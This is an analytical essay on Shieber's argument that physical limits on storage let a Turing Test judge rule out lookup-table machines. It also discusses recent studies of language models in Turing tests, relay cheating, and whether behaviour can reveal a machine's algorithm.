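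Shieber contrasts his argument with ordinary induction, such as Moor's, in which someone draws many red marbles from a jar and concludes that all the marbles are red. The sample supports a statement about probabilities, but accepting the general conclusion requires a further leap. An interactive proof, he says, avoids this leap because its conclusion remains probabilistic. But a judge who wants to decide whether a particular machine is capable still needs some idea of how common capable machines are. Giving more tests makes that estimate matter less, because once the error rate is low enough, she can trust a pass even if she assumes that capable machines are very rare.

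This part of the argument rules out the machine that types at random, but not the memorising machine, which does have the capacity in any test its table covers.

### From capacity to compactness

The conversations a judge actually holds take up very little storage. Three hundred one-minute conversations at 200 words a minute come to 60,000 words, which would fit on a floppy disk. If a machine's makers had obtained all the judge's questions in advance, they could have stored a reply to each one. A good score therefore does not directly show that the machine contains more than a small list of answers.

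To have a general capacity, a memorising machine must store replies for at least half of all possible conversations, including those the judge never tries, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. The limits of physics rule out a table that large, but only once the judge has inferred a general capacity from her sample, so Shieber needs both halves of his argument.

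To estimate the number of possible conversations, Shieber uses Claude Shannon's 1951 finding that English text carries about one bit of information per character. The figure is low because English is highly predictable. For example, "u" nearly always follows "q". At one bit per character, each additional character only doubles the number of likely texts, so there are about 2^n likely texts of n characters. A table that covered all of them would need about 2^n entries. A table that covered half would need 2^(n−1), as many as a full table for texts one character shorter. The test therefore needs to be almost the same length whether a general capacity is defined as covering 50 per cent or 100 per cent of conversations.

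A machine's storage also limits the length of the conversations it can memorise. If a machine can store S bits, and each entry takes at least one bit, its table can cover conversations of at most log₂ S characters. Shieber calls this the critical Turing Test length. No memorising machine of that size could keep passing in longer conversations.

The critical length for the largest possible machine depends on how much information the universe can hold. Shieber's first estimate is deliberately generous. Physicists expect that nothing could store information in a region smaller than the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, because resolving such fine detail would take enough energy to turn the region into a black hole. At one bit for each cube of this size, a cubic metre holds 10^105 bits. Shieber counts only the parts of the universe whose signals could have reached us since the big bang, because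 the machine couldn't use storage that can't communicate with the judge. These parts occupy at most 10^79 cubic metres, so they hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.

Other estimates are much lower. According to the holographic principle, an idea from research on gravity and quantum theory, a region's surface area rather than its volume limits the information it can hold. On this basis Shieber puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits. In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd counted the distinct quantum states the universe could be in and arrived at 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can also store information.

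The table below converts each estimate into a length of conversation, assuming five characters per word and 200 spoken words per minute. The last row shows the length if even the estimate of 10^200 bits were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude.

| Storage in bits | Characters | Words | Seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 | 299 | 60 | 18 |
| 10^120 | 399 | 80 | 24 |
| 10^200 | 664 | 133 | 40 |
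| 10^1200 | 3,986 | 797 | 239 |

Shieber rounds the figures for 10^200 bits up to 670 characters and 140 words, and concludes that a conversation of less than a minute would reveal that the machine was memorising. Multiplying the storage by 10^1000 would make the test only six times as long, or about four minutes, which is still shorter than the five minutes in Turing's prediction.

The table fails abruptly once the test is longer than the critical length. A one-minute test at the same speed has about 1,000 characters, and a table of 10^200 bits would cover fewer than one in 10^100 of the likely conversations of that length, so a single test chosen at random would almost certainly expose the machine. The judge needs hundreds of tests only for machines whose ability is close to the threshold.

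Some of these conversions are open to dispute. Five bits per word gives about 10^30 possible sentences of twenty words, which matches Miller's count of grammatical sentences. But Block supposed that only 10^15 of those make sense, in which case a table of 10^200 bits would last for 267 words, twice as many. Shieber's condition also counts only the judge's remarks, so if the machine's replies are as long as her questions, the whole conversation takes twice the time. His speed of 200 words a minute is for speech, whereas players in a Turing Test type. If all three points are resolved in the machine's favour, with a typing speed of 40 words a minute, the table could last about thirteen minutes. "Less than a minute" is therefore too confident an estimate for a typed test, but the machine would still fall far short of the hour that Block imagined.

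Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion that a table for an hour's conversation might fit into something the size of a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. The holographic limit applies however finely one can divide matter, so he says that current physics contradicts Block's claim. This is a little strong, since the limit comes from theory and no experiment has confirmed it. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a huge margin to help Block, because at Shieber's rates an hour of speech carries 60,000 bits, and a table covering it would need about 10^18,000 entries.

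### The time needed to fetch a reply

The size of the accessible universe depends on the universe's age, which the laws of nature do not fix. An older universe with the same laws would have room for a bigger table, so the critical test length would be greater. A critic could therefore object that the argument depends on how old the universe happens to be. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, removes this dependence by accounting for the time a machine needs to retrieve a stored reply.

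One can picture the machine's storage as a sphere with the judge at its centre. No signal travels faster than light, so if the sphere has a radius of r light-seconds, a request to its edge and the reply take at least 2r seconds in total. Doubling the radius doubles this longest wait but gives only eight times as much storage, which covers three more characters of conversation, or less than a fifth of a second of talk.

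If T is the longest test that the storage could cover, in seconds, then

T = log₂(αr³)/β,

where α is the number of bits that fit into a sphere with a radius of one light-second, and β is the number of bits in a second of speech. In his calculations Shieber puts α at 4.8 × 10^131, on the assumption of one bit per Planck volume, and β at 16.7. For the machine to retrieve even one reply from its edge before the test ends, 2r must be no greater than T.

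One can find the limit by starting with the largest machine and correcting its size:

1. A machine as large as the accessible universe has enough storage for a test of 36.6 seconds. But a request to its edge would take nearly 14 billion years to bring back a reply.
2. During those 36.6 seconds, the machine can use only storage within 18.3 light-seconds of the judge. A sphere of that radius has enough storage for 27.0 seconds.
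3. In 27.0 seconds it can use only storage within 13.5 light-seconds, which is enough for 26.9 seconds.
4. Further corrections hardly change the result. The largest useful radius is 13.46 light-seconds, and the longest possible test is 26.9 seconds.

This sphere would have a radius of about four million kilometres, roughly ten times the distance to the Moon. Storage any further out could not supply a reply before the test ended, so the argument no longer depends on the age of the universe. To cover an hour of speech at the same density, the machine would need a radius of about 10^5977 light-seconds, and a reply from its edge would take more than 10^5977 seconds to arrive.

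Allowing only one round trip for the whole test is extremely generous to the machine, since in an ordinary conversation it would have to retrieve a new reply at every turn. But a stricter requirement makes surprisingly little difference. If the machine had to make a hundred round trips, its radius could be no more than 0.13 light-seconds, but it could still last 25.7 seconds. Shieber also works out the limit for several other machines:

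| Machine | Longest test in seconds |
|---|---|
| Sphere the size of the Earth, one bit per Planck volume | 25.2 |
| Sphere with a radius of one mile, one bit per Planck volume | 23.1 |
| Largest useful sphere, with storage limited by surface area | 18.0 |
| Sphere with a radius of one mile, one terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 |

Of these storage densities, Shieber considers only a terabit per cubic centimetre reasonable for an actual device. At that density, a store of memorised replies two miles across would run out after about nineteen words.

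The calculation contains a small mistake in the machine's favour. Shieber takes a metre to contain 1.616 × 10^35 Planck lengths, but the correct number is 6.2 × 10^34, because one Planck length is 1.616 × 10^-35 metres. The mistake makes the density about eighteen times too high, but it adds only about a quarter of a second to the test, because the test's length depends on the logarithm of the storage.

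Shieber says that considering communication time eliminates the "sole remaining contingent assumption" in his argument. It does eliminate assumptions about the size and age of the universe, but he still relies on the information content of English and the speed at which people talk. These are also contingent facts, though they concern the conversation rather than the machine. If the judge types at 40 words a minute, the limit rises from 26.9 seconds to about 137, which still allows only about 91 words. At either speed, it is hard to object to his conclusion that so short an exchange is incompatible with the very notion of a Turing Test.

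Shieber's conclusion is about what the laws of nature permit (nomological possibility), so it doesn't affect Block's objection to the capacity definition. But in any universe with our laws, a judge who had talked with a system for long enough could rule out that it was a memorising machine.

### What Shieber claims

In his 2007 paper, Shieber puts the results about capacity and storage together in an argument for relying on the test:

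1. *An agent that passes k tests, each lasting a minute or more, has the capacity to reply sensibly to sequences of remarks that are long enough in relation to its storage.* The chance of error is exponentially small in k.
2. *If an agent has this capacity, it is intelligent.*
3. *So an agent that passes k such tests is intelligent, with the same small chance of error.*

The statistics and the physics support the claim that passing shows a capacity, but not the claim that an agent with this capacity is intelligent. The second claim is the compactness condition, reworded in terms of the length of the test, and Shieber defends it only against Block's memorising machine. Someone could accept all his calculations and still deny that a compact machine with a capacity for sensible conversation must be intelligent.

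Searle would certainly deny it, because he holds that no machine could be intelligent merely by manipulating symbols. Shieber dismisses this view as an article of faith "too woolly to argue against".

Near the start of the paper, Shieber says he has not shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. He has shown only that Block's argument against its sufficiency fails, and some other argument might succeed. He sounds bolder in his conclusion, where he calls the test an interactive proof "of the intelligence of a subject-under-test". His argument supports the more cautious statement, which also fits his remark that Block is right, "yet Dennett may be too".

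Limits on storage do not rule out the machines Block described that simulate a person without a lookup table. One of them, at the end of his 1981 paper, is a robot that contains a description of your psychological mechanisms. When it receives input, its computer works out from the description what you would do, and the robot does it. Block thought it "hardly obvious" that this counts as thinking. Because the robot calculates its responses, it does not need an enormous table and could satisfy the compactness condition. Shieber finds the example hard to distinguish in spirit from Searle's argument. He reports that Block told him in 2002 that the passage went too far, although its hedges might make it literally true.

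## Whether Shieber's proof holds, and what it leaves out

### Assuming a limit on storage

The judge in Shieber's argument relies on the machine's replies and on the assumption that no machine can store more than a certain amount. How much a machine can store is a fact about its inner workings, so a critic might say that the test is no longer purely behavioural.

But the assumption is about machines in general, so the judge can make it without opening the one she is talking to. Similarly, a customs officer who sees a traveller carry a suitcase upstairs knows, from what he saw and a general fact about how much people can lift, that it doesn't contain a ton of gold. The judge would go beyond behaviour only if she used a fact about this particular machine, such as that it fits on a desk.

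The assumption limits what the argument can prove. Block was arguing against people who identify intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly, and he points out in a footnote that a merely possible memorising machine is enough to refute an identity. If Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, one could not be in a room without the other, even under different laws of physics. Shieber's judge only wants to know whether the machine in front of her is memorising, so a machine that our laws of nature forbid is irrelevant to her. Block could not accept Shieber's weaker standard of proof without giving up his own question, which was about every conceivable machine.

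In a 2015 blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, Shieber discusses his 2014 paper and says that he makes "no assumptions beyond the brute laws of physics". That is a fair description of his limit on storage, but a judge who wants to use the limit must also assume, without any guarantee from physics, that she has chosen her questions well and that nobody is helping the machine.

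### The questions judges ask

Shieber's bound on the chance of error assumes that the judge samples evenly from all possible sequences of remarks. If she asks some things more often than others, the calculation still works, but a pass shows only that the machine can handle more than half of what she tends to ask, and a much smaller lookup table might be able to do that.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give evidence of what judges actually ask. They ran 1,023 games with undergraduates and paid online participants. In each game, a judge had five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The machines were ELIZA and three large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a given text. In some games, two of the models also received a persona prompt telling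 them to act as a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | Persona prompt | Games in which the judge took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored higher, so it seemed more human than the people it played against. These scores measure how often judges picked the machine as the human, whereas Shieber's formula uses the percentage of conversations that a machine handles sensibly. A judge who has to choose between two players may reject one that replied sensibly because the other seemed more natural.

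The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing the underlying model. In Jones and Bergen's earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6 to 50 per cent depending on the prompt. So a low score is poor evidence that a model can't converse sensibly, and a high score partly reflects the model's conversational manner. In PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires, which the experimenters had partly done for them in the prompt.

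ELIZA, which uses a method from the 1960s, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, which shows that judges make mistakes. Repeating the test solves part of this problem, because a machine that wins 23 per cent of its games has less than one chance in ten million of winning at least 50 out of 100. But repetition only gives a more accurate estimate of how often such judges choose the machine, without improving the questions they ask.

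In Jones and Bergen's study, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, about four of them from the judge. If those four averaged ten words each, the judge typed forty words. That is more than the nineteen that would exhaust Shieber's two-mile-wide store at a realistic storage density, but far fewer than the 133 he needs to rule out the largest table the universe could hold.

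Small talk is also more predictable than the English text on which Shieber bases his estimate. Suppose that 1,000 remarks account for 94 per cent of what judges type at each turn. A table that covered only those remarks would handle 78 per cent of four-turn conversations, which is above Shieber's pass mark of 75 per cent. It would need about 1,000^4, or a trillion, replies. At a hundred characters each, they would take up 100 terabytes, which a shelf of ordinary hard disks can hold. Someone would still have to write the replies, but Shieber's limit applies only to storage.

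The table still grows exponentially, by a factor of a thousand with each further turn, so eight turns would need 10^24 replies, 10,000 times as many as Levesque thought anyone could store in 2009. A judge who makes small talk can therefore still exhaust a table, but it takes her longer. If she chose among 1,000 equally likely remarks at each turn, a store of 10^200 replies would last for 66 turns. That is more than an hour at the pace of Jones and Bergen's games, whereas Shieber estimated less than a minute.

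### Longer and stricter tests

According to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*, PNAS published Jones and Bergen's study in May 2026 together with a replication that used 15-minute conversations. The judges in the replication took GPT-5, a newer model, for the human 59.3 per cent of the time. Evidently they could not reliably pick out the machine even with three times as long, but because the model also changed, it is hard to say what effect the extra time had.

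Judges have done much better in other experiments. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave the same models two tests. In the simple one, a participant chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine. In the stricter one, the participant chatted with a person and a machine together for five minutes. A quiz screened out people who had not understood the instructions, and both human players earned a bonus if the judge identified the machine. An off-the-shelf model passed a version of the simple test but failed the stricter one.

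This confirms that a pass depends heavily on the design of the test, though the two tests differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 per cent of the time. They attribute this result to the longer conversations, but the experiment also used a different model from those in Jones and Bergen's study.

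How a judge uses her time may matter more than how much she has. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, takes from Dennett a distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". An ordinary user is having a friendly conversation when she chats with a machine and sees no reason to doubt it, while an expert is probing when she looks for abilities it lacks. The expert's questions are also a biased sample, but they are biased towards those the machine is likely to fail, so passing is stronger evidence.

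Shieber also notes in a footnote that real judges don't choose their tests independently, because they base each new one on what they noticed in the last. He says that in theory this can make errors much rarer. That is right about a judge who follows up her suspicions, but a machine's replies can also influence her questions in its favour. For example, the programs that asked Loebner Prize judges about themselves steered the conversation towards subjects the programs could handle.

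A judge can avoid her own habits and the machine's influence by leaving some of her choices to chance, as the verifier in an interactive proof does by tossing a coin. For example, she could pick three words at random from a dictionary with 20,000 entries and ask the machine to use them in a story about its morning. There are 8 trillion possible choices of three words in order, and more than 10^25 possible pairs of such requests. No one could build a table that covered them all. But a program could handle these requests without a table by putting her words into three gaps in one bland story.

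### Mixtures of tables and tricks

The program with the bland story is a small example of Block's hybrid, which combines some stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's calculation is about machines that only look up replies, so it does not apply directly to a hybrid.

It does show how much of the work the tricks would have to do. Suppose that the stored trees cover a fraction c of all conversations, and that the tricks produce sensible replies throughout a fraction t of the rest. The machine then succeeds in a fraction

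c + (1 − c)t

of all conversations. In a one-minute test, Shieber's limits make c less than one in 10^100, so the machine's success rate is practically equal to t. The trees might as well not be there. His proof therefore excludes every hybrid whose tricks could not pass without them, but no hybrid whose tricks could.

This result depends on the judge drawing her conversations evenly from all the possible ones. If she makes small talk instead, c is the share of her usual conversations that the trees cover, which may be large. If the trees cover 70 per cent of these and the tricks work in 30 per cent of the rest, a hybrid would pass 79 per cent of its tests. With even sampling, the same machine would pass only 30 per cent.

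A programmer could also save storage by having the machine look up each reply using only the judge's last two remarks. With 1,000 possible remarks, it needs a million stored replies and won't run out, however long the conversation lasts. The judge can expose it by telling it her name and asking for her name three turns later. Such a machine fits within any reasonable limit on storage, but a good test excludes it because it lacks a general capacity to reply sensibly.

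Block also describes a more ambitious machine that never runs out of conversation. If human memory could hold only 200 years of conversation, programmers might arrange the stored strings in loops that restarted after a thousand years, and nobody would notice the repetition. The loops would let the machine continue indefinitely, but it would still have to store the first thousand years, which Shieber's calculation rules out within minutes of conversation.

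The remaining hybrids are those whose tricks can handle most long conversations on any subject. "Trick" may be the wrong word here, because such a machine has some way of producing sensible replies to remarks that nobody anticipated. Having a few stored replies as well would not count against the machine, since most people answer "How are you?" from memory.

### Help from outside

All these calculations assume that the replies come from the machine under test. The judge must therefore keep her questions secret before the test, avoid colluding with the machine's makers, and make sure the machine can't pass her questions to anyone else during it.

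Shieber shows what can go wrong with a six-line program that takes two Turing Tests at once. It works as follows:

1. Take the first judge's next remark.
2. Send it to the second judge as a reply.
3. Take the second judge's next remark.
4. Send it to the first judge as a reply.
5. Repeat until the tests are over.

If a program relays remarks between two judges, each judge is talking to the other, so both find the conversation sensible. The program is as unintelligent as Block's chess player who relays moves between two grandmasters. It stores only one remark at a time, so a limit on storage can't exclude it.

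Conversation is harder to relay than chess. A chess move answers the opponent's last move and gives him a new problem, but one judge's question does not answer the other's. A judge who asks what seven times eight is and gets back a question about Shakespeare will become suspicious. The program works best when both sides are willing to chat. *Human or Not?*, an online game with more than 1.5 million players, would have suited it well because, as Rahimov and colleagues complain, its players had no fixed roles and each acted as both judge and respondent. A cheat could avoid the difficulty by connecting the judge to an accomplice who only answers.

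Cryptographers call the same weakness the mafia fraud. In a protocol that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986, a person proves his identity by showing that he knows a private key, without revealing it. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio pointed out the next year that an impostor can succeed without the key. He gets the real owner to identify himself at the same time, passes each of the verifier's messages to the owner, and gives the owner's answers to the verifier. Each proof is sound by itself, but not when someone can run two of them together.

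Repeating the test does not help against a relay. The chance of error shrinks with the number of tests only if a machine without the capacity would need luck each time, and the relay succeeds every time for the same reason. Shieber says that two simultaneous tests may provide "no evidence at all". The judge can protect herself by running one test at a time and cutting the machine's connections to the outside, but she can't confirm from the conversation that she has succeeded, so she has to inspect the wires or trust somebody who did. Relying on an inspection of the particular machine makes the test less purely behavioural than the assumption about storage did.

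Rahimov and colleagues suggest that a modern test might let both players use the internet and even work with other AI systems. That could be a good test of what a machine can achieve with the tools it would normally have. But Shieber's argument requires the machine to be isolated, so a pass would show nothing about how much the machine itself stores.

Someone who only reads the transcript can't check any of this, so the test convinces only the judge. Shieber holds that even someone who watches live gets no proof, because they can't know whether the judge and the makers have a private arrangement.

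A reader also sees only the path the conversation took, and can't try any of the other remarks a table would have to cover. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read group discussions and tried to identify those that humans had written. The length of a discussion had no statistically significant effect on their success. This fits Shieber's account, but no one in the experiment could ask questions, so it doesn't show that asking would have helped.

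### Machines that simulate a person

If a machine passes a long test in which the judge isolates it and chooses her questions well, she can conclude that it doesn't rely on a table of whole replies. But Block describes three other machines that would also pass, and he thinks they are arguably unintelligent too.

The first machine calculates the movements of every elementary particle in your body. It uses their positions, velocities and charges at one moment, and the effect of light from the screen, to work out where your typing fingers would go. Block says that while you do philosophy, the machine only computes particle trajectories that mimic your doing it. The second simulates your neurons in the same way, using a neurological theory that nobody has yet. The third is a robot that uses a psychological theory to deduce what you would say. Block later told Shieber that he had gone too far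 with this robot.

Block notes that these machines need not face a combinatorial explosion, because they solve the same equations repeatedly. If one of them can simulate you for an hour, it may be able to simulate you for a decade with the same equipment. Rough figures suggest that they would easily meet Shieber's condition. A human body contains about 10^29 elementary particles. A machine that simulated them at 1,000 bits each would need 10^32 bits, and a memorising machine with that much storage would run out of replies after about 21 words. A simulation of the brain's 10^14 synapses at 100 bits each would need 10^16 bits, which is enough to memorise conversations of about eleven words. A simulator that talks for longer than that has shown a capacity that no table of its size could have.

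Block's case that the simulators don't think is much weaker than his case against the table. He admits he lacks the space to argue for it properly, and he only sketches an argument about the third machine. He replaces its computer with a tiny person who understands only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. Someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is. The tiny person understands neither the question nor the answer, but he receives a description of the sounds, works out from the manual that you would say "Heraclitus", and makes the robot say it.

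In a footnote, Block warns against relying on such examples. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside a living brain, you might see nothing that looked like experience either. Block accepts that intuitions are easy to manipulate in this way. He even thinks that some systems containing little people who manipulate symbols *are* intelligent. But he thinks this robot is not, because its states are not causally related in the way our mental states are.

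That criterion is about how a system is organised, not how much it stores, so it is an algorithm condition. It is not clear that the other two simulators fail it. In a simulation of your neurons, each simulated neuron's state changes because of the states of the others, much as in your brain. Block also has to explain why a match with *our* mental states should matter, since he counts Martians with quite different mechanisms as intelligent.

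Still, the method of Shieber's proof does not work against simulators. A judge can expose a memorising machine because it runs out of replies, but an accurate simulation of you would reply as you would for as long as you could keep talking. If there is a difference between simulating your thoughts and having them, no further question would reveal it. Block ends his paper by doubting that unintelligent machines that pass the test share any interesting type of processing. If he is right, no single extra condition will exclude them all. With proper isolation and good sampling, a pass shows that the machine converses without an exponentially large store. Whether it thinks or only simulates someone who does depends on what it uses instead.

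## How much behaviour can reveal about an algorithm

Shieber's limit on storage rules out a giant table, but it doesn't determine what a machine must do instead. For example, a table for adding two-digit numbers needs 10,000 entries, one for every pair. It fits easily on a phone and gives exactly the same answers as a program that adds the digits and carries. A table for twenty-digit numbers would need 10^40 entries. At the terabit per cubic centimetre that Shieber thought reasonable for an actual device, it would take up about six hundred times the volume of the Earth. If a machine correctly adds twenty-digit numbers that the judge picks at random, she can conclude, as Levesque did about his longer lists, that it isn't looking up whole sums.

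But she can't tell how it carries. Suppose the sum is 4,758 + 1,367. One program uses the school method, as in Levesque's pamphlet, working from right to left and carrying as it goes, and gets 6,125. Another uses a method we can call sweeping. It first adds each column separately, which gives 5, 10, 11 and 15. It then sweeps along the row, and wherever a total is above nine, it takes away ten and adds one to the column on the left. This gives 6, 1, 2 and 5. If any total is still above nine, it sweeps again.

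The two programs agree on all 10^40 sums, so more questions won't help the judge tell them apart. Each is only a few lines long, so a stricter limit on storage won't help either. The difference hardly matters here, because most people would say that both programs add. But if intelligence depends on which procedure a system follows, the same problem could arise where the difference does matter.

### Moore's experiments on machines

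Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) appeared in *Automata Studies*, the volume in which Shannon and McCarthy described their dictionary machine. Moore's machines have a finite number of states. At each step, the machine prints a symbol that depends on its present state, then receives a symbol from the experimenter. The present state and the received symbol determine the next state.

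A machine with two states could print "even" or "odd" according to how many 1s it has received. Another machine could use four states to track the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by four, printing "even" for remainders 0 and 2 and "odd" for 1 and 3. Its states for remainders 0 and 2 are equivalent, because they lead to the same outputs whatever the experimenter types next. No experiment can tell equivalent states apart, or tell the four-state machine from the two-state one.

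Moore proved several results about such machines:

- For any machine and any finite experiment, there are other machines that behave differently but would have given the same results in that experiment. This is true even if the experimenter can use several copies of the machine.
- In a machine with *n* states, an experiment of length *n* − 1 is enough to distinguish any two states that are not equivalent.
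- Suppose a machine can get from any state to any other. Among all the machines that no experiment can distinguish from it, exactly one has the fewest states, apart from differences in how one labels them.
- If the experimenter knows how many states such a machine has, and no two of them are equivalent, she can identify it by an experiment on a single copy.

The first result applies to the weekday program whose list ends in 2099. However many dates the judge tries, some other program would give the same answers for all of them and a wrong answer for one she hasn't tried. Limiting the number of states removes this problem. Two machines with at most ten states each can be treated as one machine with at most twenty, so if their behaviour ever differs, some sequence of 19 inputs will show the difference. With two input symbols, the experimenter could try all 524,288 sequences of that length,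 each on a fresh copy of the machine.

An experimenter may be able to identify a machine in principle but need far too long to do it. Moore pointed out that a machine can work like a combination lock. Suppose it prints 0 until it receives one particular sequence of ten letters, and then prints 1. It needs only eleven states, but there are about 141 trillion possible sequences. An experimenter typing ten letters a second could take nearly 450,000 years to find the right one, and until then she can't distinguish the lock from a machine that always prints 0. Shieber's judge doesn't have this problem because she wants to know only how many conversations the machine can handle, and one exceptional sequence makes practically no difference to that.

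An experimenter can also learn more from several fresh copies of a machine than from one. Moore described a machine with four states. An experiment can distinguish any two of them, but no experiment on a single copy can always determine which state the machine started in. If the experimenter types 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4. If she types 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. Whichever symbol she types first, there are two possible starting states that she can no longer tell apart. With two copies in the same starting state, she can type 0 into one and 1 into the other.

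Experiments of this kind reveal something about the inside of a machine. Suppose an adder receives its digits one column at a time, from right to left, and must print each digit of the answer before it receives the next column. It must be in a different state after 8 + 7 than after 8 + 1, because only the first sum carries a 1 into the next column. Every such adder must therefore have some record of the carry. Similarly, a machine that can repeat the judge's name ten minutes after she gave it must be in a different state than if she had given another name. This is also true of a memorising machine, which records the name by its place in the table. The experiment shows that the machine keeps a record, but not what form the record takes or how the machine uses it.

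### Anderson on representations and processes

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as abstract statements, called propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A theory of representation makes predictions only when combined with a theory of the processes that use the representation, and a change in one theory can compensate for a change in the other.

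He gave a general recipe for such changes. A theory has a process that encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, a process *T* that transforms one representation into another, and a process *D* that turns the result into a response. The recipe goes as follows:

1. Choose a new kind of representation and a rule *f* that converts each old representation into a new one. The rule must preserve every distinction that the old representations make, and it must be possible to compute the conversion in the opposite direction, *f*⁻¹.
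2. Replace *T* with a process that converts the new representation back into the old kind, applies *T*, and converts the result into the new kind.
3. Replace *D* with a process that converts the new representation back and applies *D*.

The new theory predicts the same response to each stimulus as the original theory. It also predicts the same response times if we assume its basic operations are fast enough to fit the conversions into the time *T* took before. Anderson thought psychologists knew too little about the brain to rule out that assumption.

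This recipe is suspicious because the new theory still includes *T*. A program that stores numbers in binary, converts them to decimal, adds them by the school method and converts the answer back still uses the school method. Anderson replied that the recipe only guarantees that an equivalent theory exists, and that there is usually a simpler one.

Anderson's example was an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. On the propositional theory, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles, and changes the numbers for the angles slightly at each step. Both theories predict that people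 will take longer to answer when the letter is tilted further, although the propositional theory involves no picture. Anderson thought that changing a number gradually was no more arbitrary than turning a picture gradually.

This is a convincing case of two theories that behaviour cannot separate, but it gives Block limited support. The theories go through matching steps in the same order, and Anderson agreed with people who felt that this made the difference between them almost meaningless. Block's machine and Aunt Bertha don't go through matching steps. Block's argument depends on a difference in processing large enough to affect intelligence, whereas the recipe is designed to preserve most of the processing.

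Anderson accepted that theories of the mind can be tested. An experiment can refute a complete theory of representation and process, along with all its equivalents. He also thought that physiology, simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice. Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. One of the fallacies he alleged was the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. Another was that a propositional model deserves as much credence as an image model just because it can account for the data that support the image model. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also criticised the argument, and Anderson answered both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

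### Response times and errors

Pylyshyn wanted to show that a model is *strongly equivalent* to a mental process, meaning that it carries out the same algorithm using the same basic operations, and doesn't only give the same answers as a person. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), describes the evidence psychologists can use to establish this.

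He calls a system's built-in operations its functional architecture, and argues that any description of an algorithm assumes one. A player of Twenty Questions can halve the possibilities with each question. A computer can search a list of names in the same way only if it can tell which part of the list a name belongs to. If the designers did not build in this operation, the computer has to construct it from simpler ones, and it is then running a different algorithm.

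The time a system takes can indicate which algorithm it uses. To add 1 to a number written as twenty 9s, the sweeping method needs twenty sweeps, because each sweep moves the carry by one column. To add a number written as twenty 1s to one written as twenty 2s, it needs none. The school method works through twenty columns in both cases. If a machine takes much longer on the first sum, the judge has some reason to think that it uses the sweeping method. Pylyshyn connects response times, and measures of how much attention a task requires, with what he calls complexity equivalence. Roughly, this requires the amount of work in two processes to vary in the same way across inputs.

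Errors can also help reveal the method. If the school method loses one carry in 4,758 + 1,367, the answer is 6,115, 6,025 or 5,125. If the sweeping method misses its only sweep, it loses all three carries and gives 5,015. Pylyshyn gives the example of research on children's subtraction, in which John Seely Brown, Richard Burton and others explained apparently random mistakes by detailed rules that the children were following. For instance, a child may always take the smaller digit from the larger. Her right answers alone would not reveal this rule, but it leads her to say that 52 − 37 is 25, and we can predict that she will say 463 − 178 is 315.

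*The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that some educated adults classify 798 as odd. The general pattern of mistakes appears even without time pressure and in people who can define the category. A sizeable minority also believe that 400 is more even than 798. A program that only checked whether the last digit was even would treat the two numbers the same, so these people are probably doing something else, such as judging how typical the number looks.

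Pylyshyn makes modest claims for these methods and says that no simple method guarantees the right answer. People who think aloud while solving a problem may leave out steps or make up reasons afterwards. Evidence of an intermediate step shows that an operation is not basic, but failing to find one doesn't show that the operation is basic, since a better experiment might reveal smaller steps.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the stronger objection that neither processing times nor verbal reports can help anyone choose between computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. The case of the adders suggests why. A delay of twenty units indicates twenty sweeps only if each sweep takes about the same time. If the hardware could carry out a sweep in many ways, at different speeds, the delay would be weak evidence of the number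 of steps.

Anderson and Pylyshyn are therefore closer than they first appear. Anderson denies that behaviour alone can single out one theory, while Pylyshyn supplements behaviour with assumptions about the basic operations and looks for the best explanation. Psychologists can often defend such assumptions because they study one species, whose members have similar brains and rarely try to hide how they do a task such as subtraction.

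A machine in a Turing Test is meant to pass for a human, so it may make mistakes on purpose, as Turing expected. Even a memorising machine can fake delays. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. He therefore stores a time in milliseconds with each character of a reply. The machine starts a clock when it receives a remark and prints each character at its stored time, so it can also reproduce her hesitations over a word.

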